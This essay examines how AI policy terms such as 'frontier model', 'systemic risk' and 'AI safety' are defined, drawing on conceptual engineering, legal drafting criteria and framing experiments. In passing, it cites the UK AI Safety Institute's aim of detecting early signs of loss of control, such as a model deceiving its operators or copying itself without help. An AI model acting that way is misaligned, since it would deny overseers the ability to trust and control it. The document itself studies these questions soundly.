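# How AI Safety Terms Are Defined and What Their Definitions Do to Policy

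## What it means to engineer a concept, and how to test one

Policy on artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a few terms, such as "frontier model", "general-purpose AI", "systemic risk" and "model safety". Officials, researchers and companies shaped each term for a purpose, and a law that uses one applies only to what the term's definition covers. Philosophers call the deliberate assessment and repair of concepts conceptual engineering. It began with concepts from science and logic and later spread to social categories such as race and marriage. It also offers a way to judge whether a term in AI policy serves its purpose.

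Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly the upper limit for the most capable models of 2024. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations is presumed to belong to the class "with systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and a training cost of more than $100 million, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. If he had signed it, the developer would have had extra duties under the EU law but not under the California one, for the same model. The Institute for Law and AI compares these definitions in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

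An AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes an input, such as a question, and computes an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training the model. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It appealed to lawmakers because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts.

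### Carnap's fish

The philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap gave the classic account of how to deliberately improve a concept. He called the method explication. It replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for a stated use. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) retells one of his standard examples, the concept *fish*. The everyday concept suits fishmongers and once included whales. Zoologists replaced it because they needed a concept that would serve biological theory, not because fishmongers had misused the word. Carnap called the new concept *piscis* and defined it, with some simplification, as a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate, which excludes whales.

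The work starts with the old word. Its various uses need separating, since "true" in "true sentence" calls for different treatment from "true" in "true friend", and examples and counterexamples help to mark off the use in question. Only then does the replacement come in, with explicit rules for applying it. Carnap judged the result by four criteria, all of them matters of degree:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in place of the old one where it matters, although even clear cases may move, as whales did.
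- Exactness: the new concept leaves less room for interpretation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* article reports Carnap's sympathy for a definition by Arne Naess, on which one expression is more precise than another if its admissible interpretations form a non-empty proper subset of the other's. It rules some readings out, adds none and leaves at least one.
- Fruitfulness: people can state many general laws with it.
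- Simplicity: this decides between candidates that already do well on the other three.

No replacement is uniquely correct, because the best one depends on how it will be used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap notes that several explications of one word can exist side by side for different purposes. It also describes how many scientific concepts have moved from a yes-or-no concept ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") to a number ("25 degrees"). AI lawmakers have similarly moved from "powerful" to a count of operations. But while temperature measures warmth itself, a count of operations measures only something that went into making the model, and a developer with a more efficient method can reach the same capability with fewer operations. A definition of this kind is very exact but may still miss what its drafters cared about.

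### Concepts with a social purpose

Carnap's idea of fruitfulness suits scientists looking for general laws, but it suits legislatures badly, because they sort people and products in order to treat them differently. Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asks what purposes a social concept should serve and revises the concept to serve them, a method known as ameliorative inquiry. Thomasson, in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, describes this as broadening Carnap's project from improving concepts for science to improving concepts of race and gender for the sake of justice. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have since asked Haslanger's sort of question about the term "AI safety".

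A concept can be improved in two ways. People can come to understand better what it already covers, as when research shows that poverty takes different forms depending on age, gender and place. Or they can change what it covers. Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, gives three kinds of reason for doing so. First, the change can make truths more accessible, such as certain facts about injustice that were hard to notice or state while "race" picked out only biological groups. Second, it can make coordination easier. "Lunch" once meant a light meal at any hour, but now a guest invited to lunch knows roughly when to arrive. Third, it can be morally required, as when the legal meaning of "marriage" had to change before same-sex couples could marry.

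The marriage case applies most directly to law. Thomasson points out that reformers dropped the condition that a marriage joins one man and one woman, but kept the thousands of legal rights that come with being married. A legal term therefore has conditions for when it applies and consequences when it does, and a drafter can change either without changing the other. Whether the conditions are good depends on the consequences, so it makes little sense to ask if 10²⁵ operations is the right threshold without asking what happens to the developers above it.

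Haslanger also distinguishes the manifest concept, which people say they apply, from the operative concept, which explains how they actually apply the word. For example, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act applied to "AI systems", which it defined. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett 2019, later revised to discuss the proposal) calls the term an "empty shell". The substance was in two annexes, one listing technical approaches and the other listing high-risk applications, so a debate about the nature of intelligence would have revealed little about which companies had duties. In Haslanger's terms, the manifest concept was artificial intelligence, and the operative concept was closer to "software built by a listed method for a listed use".

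Herman Cappelen's definition covers all of this work. In Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, he divides conceptual engineering into assessing "representational devices" (a cover term for concepts, words and their meanings), proposing ways to improve them, and trying to put the improvements into effect. Anyone who finds a defect can live with it, abandon the concept, improve it, or replace it for certain purposes. Chalmers, in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, adds that an engineer may design a new concept or fix an old one, and may keep the old word or pick another. In AI policy, "foundation model" was introduced as a new phrase, while "systemic risk" came from finance and took on a new meaning.

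### Does a new definition change the subject?

Peter Strawson, a philosopher of ordinary language, thought that explication avoids the problems it is meant to solve. In his view, someone who wonders what knowledge or freedom amounts to in daily life gets no help from rules for an exact scientific substitute, and to offer such rules is "to change the subject". Carnap replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that many philosophical puzzles exist only because ordinary language is vague and ambiguous, so a puzzle that disappears in a more exact language was a confusion to begin with. He added that no sharp line divides ordinary from constructed languages, because constructed languages became precise gradually.

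Haslanger considers a stricter version of the objection, in which someone proposes to exclude one breed from the concept *dog*. If the set of things a concept covers is essential to it, this proposal can only put a different concept behind the same word, not improve the old one, and people may not notice the switch. Haslanger replies that some social concepts play a particular role in how people deal with one another, and that this role can sometimes justify reformers in describing their work as an improvement of the old concept.

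For a lawmaker, the risk of confusion matters more than whether a redefined term still expresses the same concept. Zoologists and fishmongers could each keep their own concept because they seldom had to settle anything together, but engineers, ministers and judges do. The Institute for Law and AI's review *Concepts in advanced AI governance* covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, and notes that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. Three officials may therefore agree that frontier models need oversight while each has a different set of models in mind. This is why part of Strawson's complaint still stands after Carnap's reply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson also held that anyone who offers a replacement concept must show how it relates to the original. It is fair to ask the same of a statute that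 gives a familiar word a new meaning.

### Who controls what a word means?

Cappelen himself raised a more practical doubt about whether people can control what words mean. A word's meaning depends on patterns of use, its history and how experts interact, and nobody fully understands these. Haslanger quotes him as arguing that people could not control them even if they did, because past facts help to fix what words mean, "but we can't change the past". He still expects people to keep trying.

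Thomasson thinks the task is less hopeless. She argues that words, like tools, have rules of use, so changing a word's meaning is a way of changing a social norm. People change norms through argument, the example of trendsetters, and formal stipulation by governments and professional bodies. In 2006, for example, the International Astronomical Union stipulated that a planet is a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. This removed Pluto from the list of planets and left the other eight.

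A statute needs even less cooperation from ordinary speakers. It can define a term for its own purposes, and that definition governs within its scope, however people use the term elsewhere. This answers much of Cappelen's doubt, but not all of it. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* warns that courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may not match what specialists understand by "frontier AI" or "advanced AI". If a legislature leaves such a term undefined, those courts will interpret it according to common usage.

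Agencies have less power to define terms than legislatures do. An American energy statute covers "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule that applied the phrase to motors of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower is too powerful to be small. In 2011 the court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department's reasonable reading, as doctrine then required. The Supreme Court has since abolished that doctrine, in *Loper Bright*. A court would now be more likely to choose the reading more faithful to the statute, unless Congress had authorised the department to define the phrase. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* expects the same difficulty for any federal agency that tries to define "frontier model" without clear permission.

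### What a legal definition must do

Because legal definitions bind people, they must also meet requirements that scientific ones need not. Schuett found that scholars of AI law tended to take these requirements for granted, so he listed six and traced each to European and American law or to good drafting practice.

| Requirement | What it asks of a definition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No over-inclusion | Leave out cases that the rule's aim gives no reason to regulate | Proportionality |
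| No under-inclusion | Take in the cases that the rule's aim does give reason to regulate | Effectiveness |
| Precision | Make clear whether a particular case falls under it | Legal certainty; the US vagueness doctrine |
| Understandability | Keep to the natural use of language, so that non-experts can apply it | Legal certainty; the US vagueness doctrine |
| Practicability | Let people decide a case with little effort, from information they usually have | Good legislative practice |
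| Flexibility | Use only elements that are unlikely to change soon | Good legislative practice |

Precision corresponds to Carnap's exactness, and understandability to his similarity. Flexibility has no counterpart on his list. Zoologists can revise *piscis* whenever they like, and there is no legal penalty for misclassifying an animal.

Schuett then tested existing definitions of AI against the list, and they failed on over-inclusion, under-inclusion and precision. A definition based on achieving goals in the world covers game-playing programs, which need no regulation, but excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goals. Schuett advised against using "AI" to set the scope of a law and proposed defining the sources of risk instead: the technical approach, the application and the capability. His example rule covers law-enforcement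 facial recognition based on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. By his scoring, each element is precise but none alone avoids both over-inclusion and under-inclusion, so he combines all three.

The combination works well for a product with one use but less well for a system with thousands. Schuett expected this problem with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He thought that lists of applications would be of little help there and that lawmakers would have to rely on capabilities. Today's general-purpose models already present the same problem.

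*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that each element of a definition should match something people can observe or document, so that courts can apply it without deep technical expertise, and that the boundary should fall where obligations attach. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* adds that a developer should be able to tell before release, and ideally before training, whether a model will fall under the rule. The same review warns that the requirements can conflict. For instance, a number in a statute is precise and practicable, but those same qualities may keep it from lasting.

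Two older cases show how definitions fail with time. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by its speed, at first 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed that mark, and officials had to update it six times within a decade. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space and banned placing them "in orbit". Soviet engineers, who had a motive to look for a gap in the wording, then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. AI developers can make definitions fail in both ways, since they improve their methods every year and also know where the legal lines are.

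### Six questions

These sources suggest six questions to ask of any term in AI policy.

1. *Which decision does the term trigger?* Schuett takes from the lawyer Jacob Turner the advice to ask why anyone needs to define AI before asking what AI is. A term may set the agenda of a summit, direct research money or expose a company to fines, and a definition loose enough for a summit may be useless to a court.

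2. *What is in its extension?* The extension of a term is the set of things it covers. The wording of a definition gives only the manifest answer. For the operative one it is necessary to read the annexes and exemptions, see how officials apply them, and name actual models on either side of the line.

3. *What proxy does it use?* A proxy is a measurable feature that stands in for the one that matters. In a compute threshold, training compute stands in for capability, and capability stands in for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* cautions that definitions with several layers of proxies easily lose touch with their purpose, and cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

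4. *What does each kind of error cost?* Over-inclusion burdens developers of harmless models and uses up regulators' time. Under-inclusion leaves a dangerous model without oversight, and the public bears the result. An unclear boundary brings costs of its own, because cautious companies do more than the law requires and others break it without meaning to. How many needless cases are worth accepting to avoid one missed case depends on how bad the missed case could be, and people who disagree about the dangers of AI will disagree about that too.

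5. *Who can revise it, and how fast?* A legislature's definition has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, but it is slow to amend. American agencies can move faster, although the usual procedure of public notice and comment still takes from several months to several years. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may amend the compute threshold itself when technology changes.

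6. *What harm does it leave unnamed?* Activists at Cornell University coined "sexual harassment" in 1975. The behaviour was not new, but Thomasson credits the phrase with getting people to identify it, to see it as a problem and to treat it as something the law could prohibit. A policy vocabulary that has words only for the largest models and the worst disasters may leave people without a name for the harm that an ordinary system does to them, and so without an obvious place to take the complaint.

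## Experiments on whether wording changes judgement

Thomasson's account of "sexual harassment" assumes that a word can have effects of its own. A word might affect policy by changing public opinion, by determining who has duties under a rule, or by determining which experts and budgets people treat as belonging to a topic. Most of the experiments test effects on public opinion, and the effects they report vary a great deal with the setting.

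### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city and half that it was a virus "infecting" it, with the same crime figures in both versions. The students wrote what Addison should do, and two coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher penalties) and social reform (better schools, less poverty). Enforcement made up 74% of the answers from students who had read about a beast and 56% from those who had read about a virus. When asked what had influenced them most, only 15 students named the metaphor, while the vast majority named the statistics.

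In a second experiment, the two versions differed by one word in the opening sentence, "beast" or "virus". Among 253 American adults recruited online, 71% of those who read "beast" favoured enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". The metaphor had no effect in two further experiments. In one, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor (64% and 65% favoured enforcement). In the other, the metaphor came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor at the start gives readers a frame for interpreting whatever follows. For example, readers understand a sentence about the city's weakened "defense systems" differently depending on whether the threat is a beast or a virus. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found the effect again when people chose from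 a list of policies instead of writing their own.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) could not reproduce the effect. They ran four experiments with the same list of policies, one in Dutch and three in English, and added a version that called crime simply "a problem". The choice of word made no difference in any of the four. In the first two, they asked for people's preferences before and after reading, and reading about crime shifted those preferences toward enforcement whichever word people read. On a scale from 0 (a person's top two choices are both reforms) to 2 (both are enforcement), the Dutch average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 and the American one from 0.75 to 1.15. Each of the first three experiments had about 250 participants and less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so the team ran a fourth with 1,026. In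 that experiment, the averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, traced the disagreement to a single item on the list, neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, which both teams had counted as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), 35 people rated it 59 on average in 2011, but 242 people rated it 37 on average in 2014. When the item was counted as reform, the predicted effect of about 5 percentage points appeared in both the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues and a new one with 526 people. Under the old classification, the difference in the combined data ran in the opposite direction.

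Reclassifying an answer after a null result is a weak defence on its own, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran an experiment without the disputed item, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education. Of those who had read "beast", 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% of those who had read "virus". If the word had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time, so this is modest evidence that the word influenced the choice. In 2011 they had described the effect of a metaphor as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans, but by 2015 they estimated the metaphor's effect at 5 to 7 percentage points and the party difference at 10 to 20.

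They also doubted that "problem" was a neutral comparison. People rated a crime "problem" as much less severe (58 out of 100) than a "beast" (80) or a "virus" (78), so swapping the words changes the perceived severity as well as the metaphor. AI terms present the same difficulty, because no name for an AI system is obviously neutral enough to serve as a baseline.

### What people hear in "AI"

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, avoided the problem of a neutral baseline by comparing ten terms that researchers use for software that makes or supports decisions. They showed each of 397 people one term. "Artificial intelligence" scored 4.01 out of 5 for competence, and "sophisticated statistical model" scored 3.44. People also attributed more human qualities, such as intentions, to "artificial intelligence" than to most of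 the other terms. The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the software seemed and 11% of the variation in how complex it seemed.

The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Here the term made no significant difference. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human hid any effect, because people may have heard every term simply as "not a human".

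For their second study, 622 people read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one story the system tells him which machine part to check, and in the other it evaluates his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. Only the name of the decision-maker varied, and one group read about a human manager instead. The average ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

| Who or what decides | Evaluating Chris: fairness | Evaluating Chris: trust | Assigning work: fairness | Assigning work: trust |
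|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

When the system evaluated Chris, "artificial intelligence" received the lowest fairness rating, and "sophisticated statistical model" scored about a point higher. When the system assigned work, the ratings were close together and "sophisticated statistical model" came last. No term reliably improved the ratings, and the task mattered more than the term. The fairness rating for "artificial intelligence" was 2.6 points higher for work assignment than for evaluation. The term had no effect on responses to a longer questionnaire about whether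 the procedure was just.

The participants knew almost nothing about the system except its name. Langer and colleagues expect names to matter less once people learn how a system works or how often it is right. A legislator who has sat through hearings on a bill has much more information than Chris's story gave the participants. The participants were mostly British, came from an online panel and did not represent the wider population. They rated fairness and trust, not support for regulation. The researchers suggested that the European Commission's "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" might have attracted less public interest if the title had ended in "Computer Programs", but they did not test this.

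### Do stories about extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics of the term "existential risk" object mainly to the stories of human extinction that come with it, which they say draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from the first half of 2024 that tested this claim. They had 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

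Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how large their impact would be. Headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment, people who had read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. In every group of the third experiment, including the control group, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely.

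One result fits the critics' view. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses (adjusted p = 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05). In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, ratings were 0.11 points higher after the catastrophe headlines, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Together, the results count against the idea that frightening headlines make individual readers care less about present harms. However, the experiments tested only a single exposure, and people could rate both kinds of harm as highly as they liked.

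Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* as campaigners who want more public pressure for AI regulation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most. Because the messages differed in subject, the test cannot isolate the effect of wording. They also report that about 60% of people in various polls worry about losing control of AI, but that the public ranks AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. They cite research finding that elites and institutions shape policy more than the public does when an issue ranks low. If that is right, a change in wording could shift many people's opinions without changing any law.

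### From opinion to duties and budgets

A survey experiment could detect the effect of renaming a legal category, but it would miss a change in which models the category covers. Suppose the European Union renamed its class of models "with systemic risk" as "Category B" and changed nothing else. A survey might find that people worried less about Category B, but the same developers would have the same duties. If the EU instead kept the name and raised the compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, few people would notice, but a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would now fall below the threshold. To study coverage, a researcher has to read the definition and its exemptions and check which models they include.

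When a statute leaves a term undefined, many courts turn to its ordinary meaning, so public opinion about the term can affect what the law covers. The ratings of neighbourhood watch suggest that ordinary categories can shift within three years, although the 2011 sample was small. Classification can also matter a great deal outside the law. The two teams disagreed about whether the metaphor had any effect, and the answer depended on whether neighbourhood watch counted as enforcement or reform.

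How experts and funders set priorities is harder to study by survey, because a few people with limited money and time make those decisions. A member of the public can become more worried about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a funder with a fixed budget has to divide the money between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly says that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

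Researchers could test whether a programme's name affects funding decisions by giving two panels of grant reviewers the same proposals, telling one panel that the programme is called "AI safety" and the other that it is called "AI security", and comparing what they fund. For a ministry or public institute, the better evidence would be its records of grants, job advertisements and committee members before and after a change of name.

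### Do interests choose the words?

A sceptic could accept all of these experiments and still think that words have little effect in politics. On this view, companies, ministries and campaigners already know which policy they want and choose the word that suits it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky note that President Reagan declared a "war on drugs" in the 1980s, that policies in line with it required longer sentences, and that the American incarceration rate has more than quadrupled since. But a president who already wanted longer sentences would have had good reason to talk of war. An experiment can assign readers "beast" or "virus" at random, but political speakers choose their own words, so a link between a word and a policy does not show that the word had any effect.

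There is evidence that people choose AI terms to gain an advantage. Langer and colleagues cite reports that many European companies falsely claimed to use AI in their products, and suggest that the term appealed to them because people associate it with complexity and potential. Hoes and Gilardi cite critics who think that talk of existential risk serves technology companies. Trippenbach and colleagues choose their own messages by testing them, but they attribute American policy's likely support for faster AI development to the industry's lobbying and the Trump administration's views.

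People who take care over words expect them to have an effect, but they may be wrong about its size. A better reason to doubt the sceptic is that a definition determines what a rule covers. An interest may explain the definition's wording, but the definition still binds people after that interest has changed or its supporters have left office. The wording can also work against its drafters. In the Outer Space Treaty, the words "in orbit" left room to argue that the ban did not cover a weapon completing less than a full orbit.

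The most useful evidence would come from cases where a definition's effect changes although nobody has changed their mind about the policy, for instance because of a translation error or because technology has passed a numerical threshold. The wording has an effect of its own if officials keep applying the text when it no longer produces the result they want, while interests matter more if officials quickly revise or ignore it. The American export controls on computers offer evidence for both, because officials kept revising the limit on computer speed and the controls still failed for a time.

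Another comparison is possible when a developer's model falls under one law but not another, because the developer's commercial interests are much the same in both places. If the developer tests and reports on the model only where the law requires it, the definition makes a difference. If it does so in both places, the cause is more likely to be its customers, its reputation or its own safety policy.

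A stronger test of the effect on opinion would give people rival terms from opposing sides and a proper description of the system, then ask which bill they support, both immediately and some weeks later. If the effect disappeared under those conditions, the sceptic would be right about opinion, but the result would not show that the sceptic was right about coverage. For budgets, the most important evidence is the order of events. If the money and staff moved before the new name arrived, the name only described a decision already made. If the name came first, and the same staff with the same budget and no new instructions then began to study different harms, the name is a more plausible cause.

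## "AI safety" and "AI security": what the field's name includes

"AI safety" is the name of a research field, and until 2025 it was also in the names of a British and an American government institute. People who use the phrase disagree about which harms it covers. Some include biased hiring software and leaked personal data. Others mean mainly the danger that very capable systems could kill or disempower people on a large scale. Funders and ministers look for experts under the heading "AI safety", so how they define it affects who gets money and who gives advice.

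### Three conceptions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three ways of deciding whether a research project belongs to AI safety:

- The Safety Conception: a project belongs if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.
- The Catastrophic Conception: the field exclusively or mainly concerns catastrophic harms from future systems.
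- The Engineering Conception: a project belongs if it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. Safety engineers identify the hazards of a system, estimate how likely each one is and recommend ways to reduce the risk.

The Safety Conception covers harms of any size, whenever they occur, so research on bias, misinformation and privacy counts as AI safety as fully as research on AI-assisted terrorism does. Without its condition about methods, the Engineering Conception would be the same as the Safety Conception, because it would require only that AI safety share safety engineering's aim of reducing harm.

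Many researchers would probably accept the Safety Conception if asked. An influential 2016 research agenda by Amodei and colleagues, for example, described the field's subject as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Other descriptions are narrower. Wikipedia's article begins with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. In 2021, researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined the field as work to make machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". A 2024 study of the field's researchers by Ahmed and colleagues described them as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the Safety Conception may be close to the field's manifest concept but is not its operative one.

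Most of this evidence is definitions and mission statements, which show what people say they study. A count of accepted papers, funded projects or hired researchers would show more about how they apply the term. Separate "ethics" and "safety" teams inside AI companies would also be better evidence of this, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention them only at the end, when they advise companies not to have them.

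Their main example of the Engineering Conception is a 2023 proposal by Weidinger and colleagues, who wanted to unite researchers on ethical and extreme risks under an approach inspired by safety engineering. Taken strictly, this conception would exclude much familiar work. Philosophers who ask whether an intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power do not use engineering methods, and neither do policy researchers who propose licences for models above a certain training compute.

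### Two purposes for the concept

Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between the three by following Haslanger and asking what a concept of AI safety is for. They say it should explain why the field's typical research programmes belong together and help reduce the harms that AI systems cause. In their view, a concept helps or hurts people indirectly, through decisions about which projects to fund and which experts to consult.

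The first consideration is how well each definition explains what the field includes. A philosopher who studies power-seeking and an engineer who builds a detector for unusual inputs do very different work, but both are trying to prevent harm from AI. The Engineering Conception leaves out the philosopher's work. The Catastrophic Conception also explains less, because most technical research in the field consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods are much the same whatever the size of the harm. A language model produces hate speech and instructions for making bombs for the same reason, which is that its training text contained both. Putting the two problems in different fields would hide their common cause.

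They generalise from these comparisons that any narrower concept would lose such connections and any wider one would take in projects with nothing in common. The second claim is weaker, because "AI ethics" covers harm, justice and legitimacy, and people still recognise it as a field.

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and governments consult people only for their knowledge of preventing harm. The Catastrophic Scenario is the same except that the community considers only catastrophic harms from future systems, and in the Engineering Scenario it considers only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect these two communities to prevent less harm than the first, because each restriction automatically lowers the priority of some useful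 projects and excludes some useful experts.

They see two further problems with the Catastrophic Conception. The first is that it would keep out researchers who don't already accept it. If two teams ran the same experiment on a current model and made the same discovery, but only one presented its results as a lesson about future systems, only that team's paper would count as AI safety. People who already accept the Catastrophic Conception are the most likely to present their work that way. The second problem is that companies could profess a concern for safety while resisting effective regulation, a practice that critics call safety-washing.

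They therefore recommend that research on social and catastrophic harms appear at the same conferences and in the same journals. They also recommend that people who study toxic output follow work on how models compute their answers, and that people who study deception by AI draw on research about misinformation. Funders, they argue, should accept projects that never mention catastrophe.

### Would a wide field neglect the worst harms?

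One objection to the Safe Scenario is that research on catastrophe would get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. It will still come first if it prevents more harm than other work, but they suspect that it does not, in which case it should not come first.

The reply holds for a community that can judge merits accurately, because someone who can identify the best project will do at least as well choosing from the full list as from part of it. Funders often cannot identify the best project. Suppose one project has a one-in-a-million chance of averting a disaster that would kill a billion people, and another is certain to save 100 lives. The first saves 1,000 lives on average, so it is the better choice. But if its chance of success is really one in a hundred million, it saves only 10 on average, and the second is better. A grant committee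 has no experiment it could run to find out which probability is correct.

There is also more evidence for some harms than for others. A biased hiring tool leaves a record of applicants and rejections, while nobody has data on a permanent loss of human control over AI. Reviewers who prefer measurable results will tend to favour the hiring project even where the other would prevent more harm. A reserved budget for catastrophic risk can correct for this, but it will also fund some weak projects. Likewise, a reserved budget can protect research on bias if a committee finds extinction more exciting than discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi's finding concerns individual readers and does not establish how such a committee would choose.

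Catastrophic risk may also need its own methods and institutions. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only governments can run national security tests, because these require access to very sensitive knowledge. The institute planned to study effects on society partly after a model's release, using usage data and incident reports. It also wanted to detect warning signs of loss of control early, such as a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself without help. The three jobs require different staff and data, and the first also requires security clearance.

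This is a good argument for specialised teams, but the British plan put all of them in one institute and called all of their work safety. Cancer specialists likewise have their own hospitals and journals, but they are not the only people who practise medicine. The need for specialists therefore does not refute the Safety Conception as an account of the field. It does count against the advice that companies should merge their ethics and safety teams. Shared conferences have few drawbacks, but a merged team might lose expertise, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini give no example of a merger that reduced harm.

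### What harm reduction leaves out

Even the Safety Conception does not cover everything that can go wrong with AI, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out to show that their concept is not trivially broad. Much work on AI concerns power and legitimacy, and they think these questions are poorly framed in terms of harm reduction. Suppose a welfare office adopts a system that decides claims accurately and without bias, but the claimants had no say in the choice and cannot contest a decision. A researcher who looks only for harm may find little to fix, but it is still fair to ask whether the office had any right to hand over the decision.

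Accountability rules are also hard to classify as safety, because although they may prevent future harm, their main purpose is justice for people a system has already harmed. Similarly, an explanation can help someone understand or challenge a decision to refuse them a loan, even if it does nothing to improve the system. Research on how AI could support new forms of political representation also falls outside safety, because it aims to provide a benefit rather than prevent harm.

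A less obvious exclusion affects people who question the field's assumptions. AI safety research usually assumes that a certain outcome is harmful and that someone can measure it. People who question either assumption, for instance by doubting that anyone can measure "fairness", often end up outside the field on this account. If a ministry consulted only safety researchers, they would then advise it on how to reduce a harm without having been asked whether it is the right one to reduce.

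The boundary of AI safety is also hard to draw. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count research on the private concentration of power as clearly part of AI safety, but place many other questions about power outside it. Perhaps they mean that the effects of concentrated power are harms, while the right to exercise power is a separate matter. They allow one piece of work to belong to several fields, which suggests that governments would do better to seek advice on legitimacy and justice under those names than to broaden "safety" further. This becomes difficult only when "AI safety" is the only field with funding and a say in policy.

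### How "safety" came to cover more

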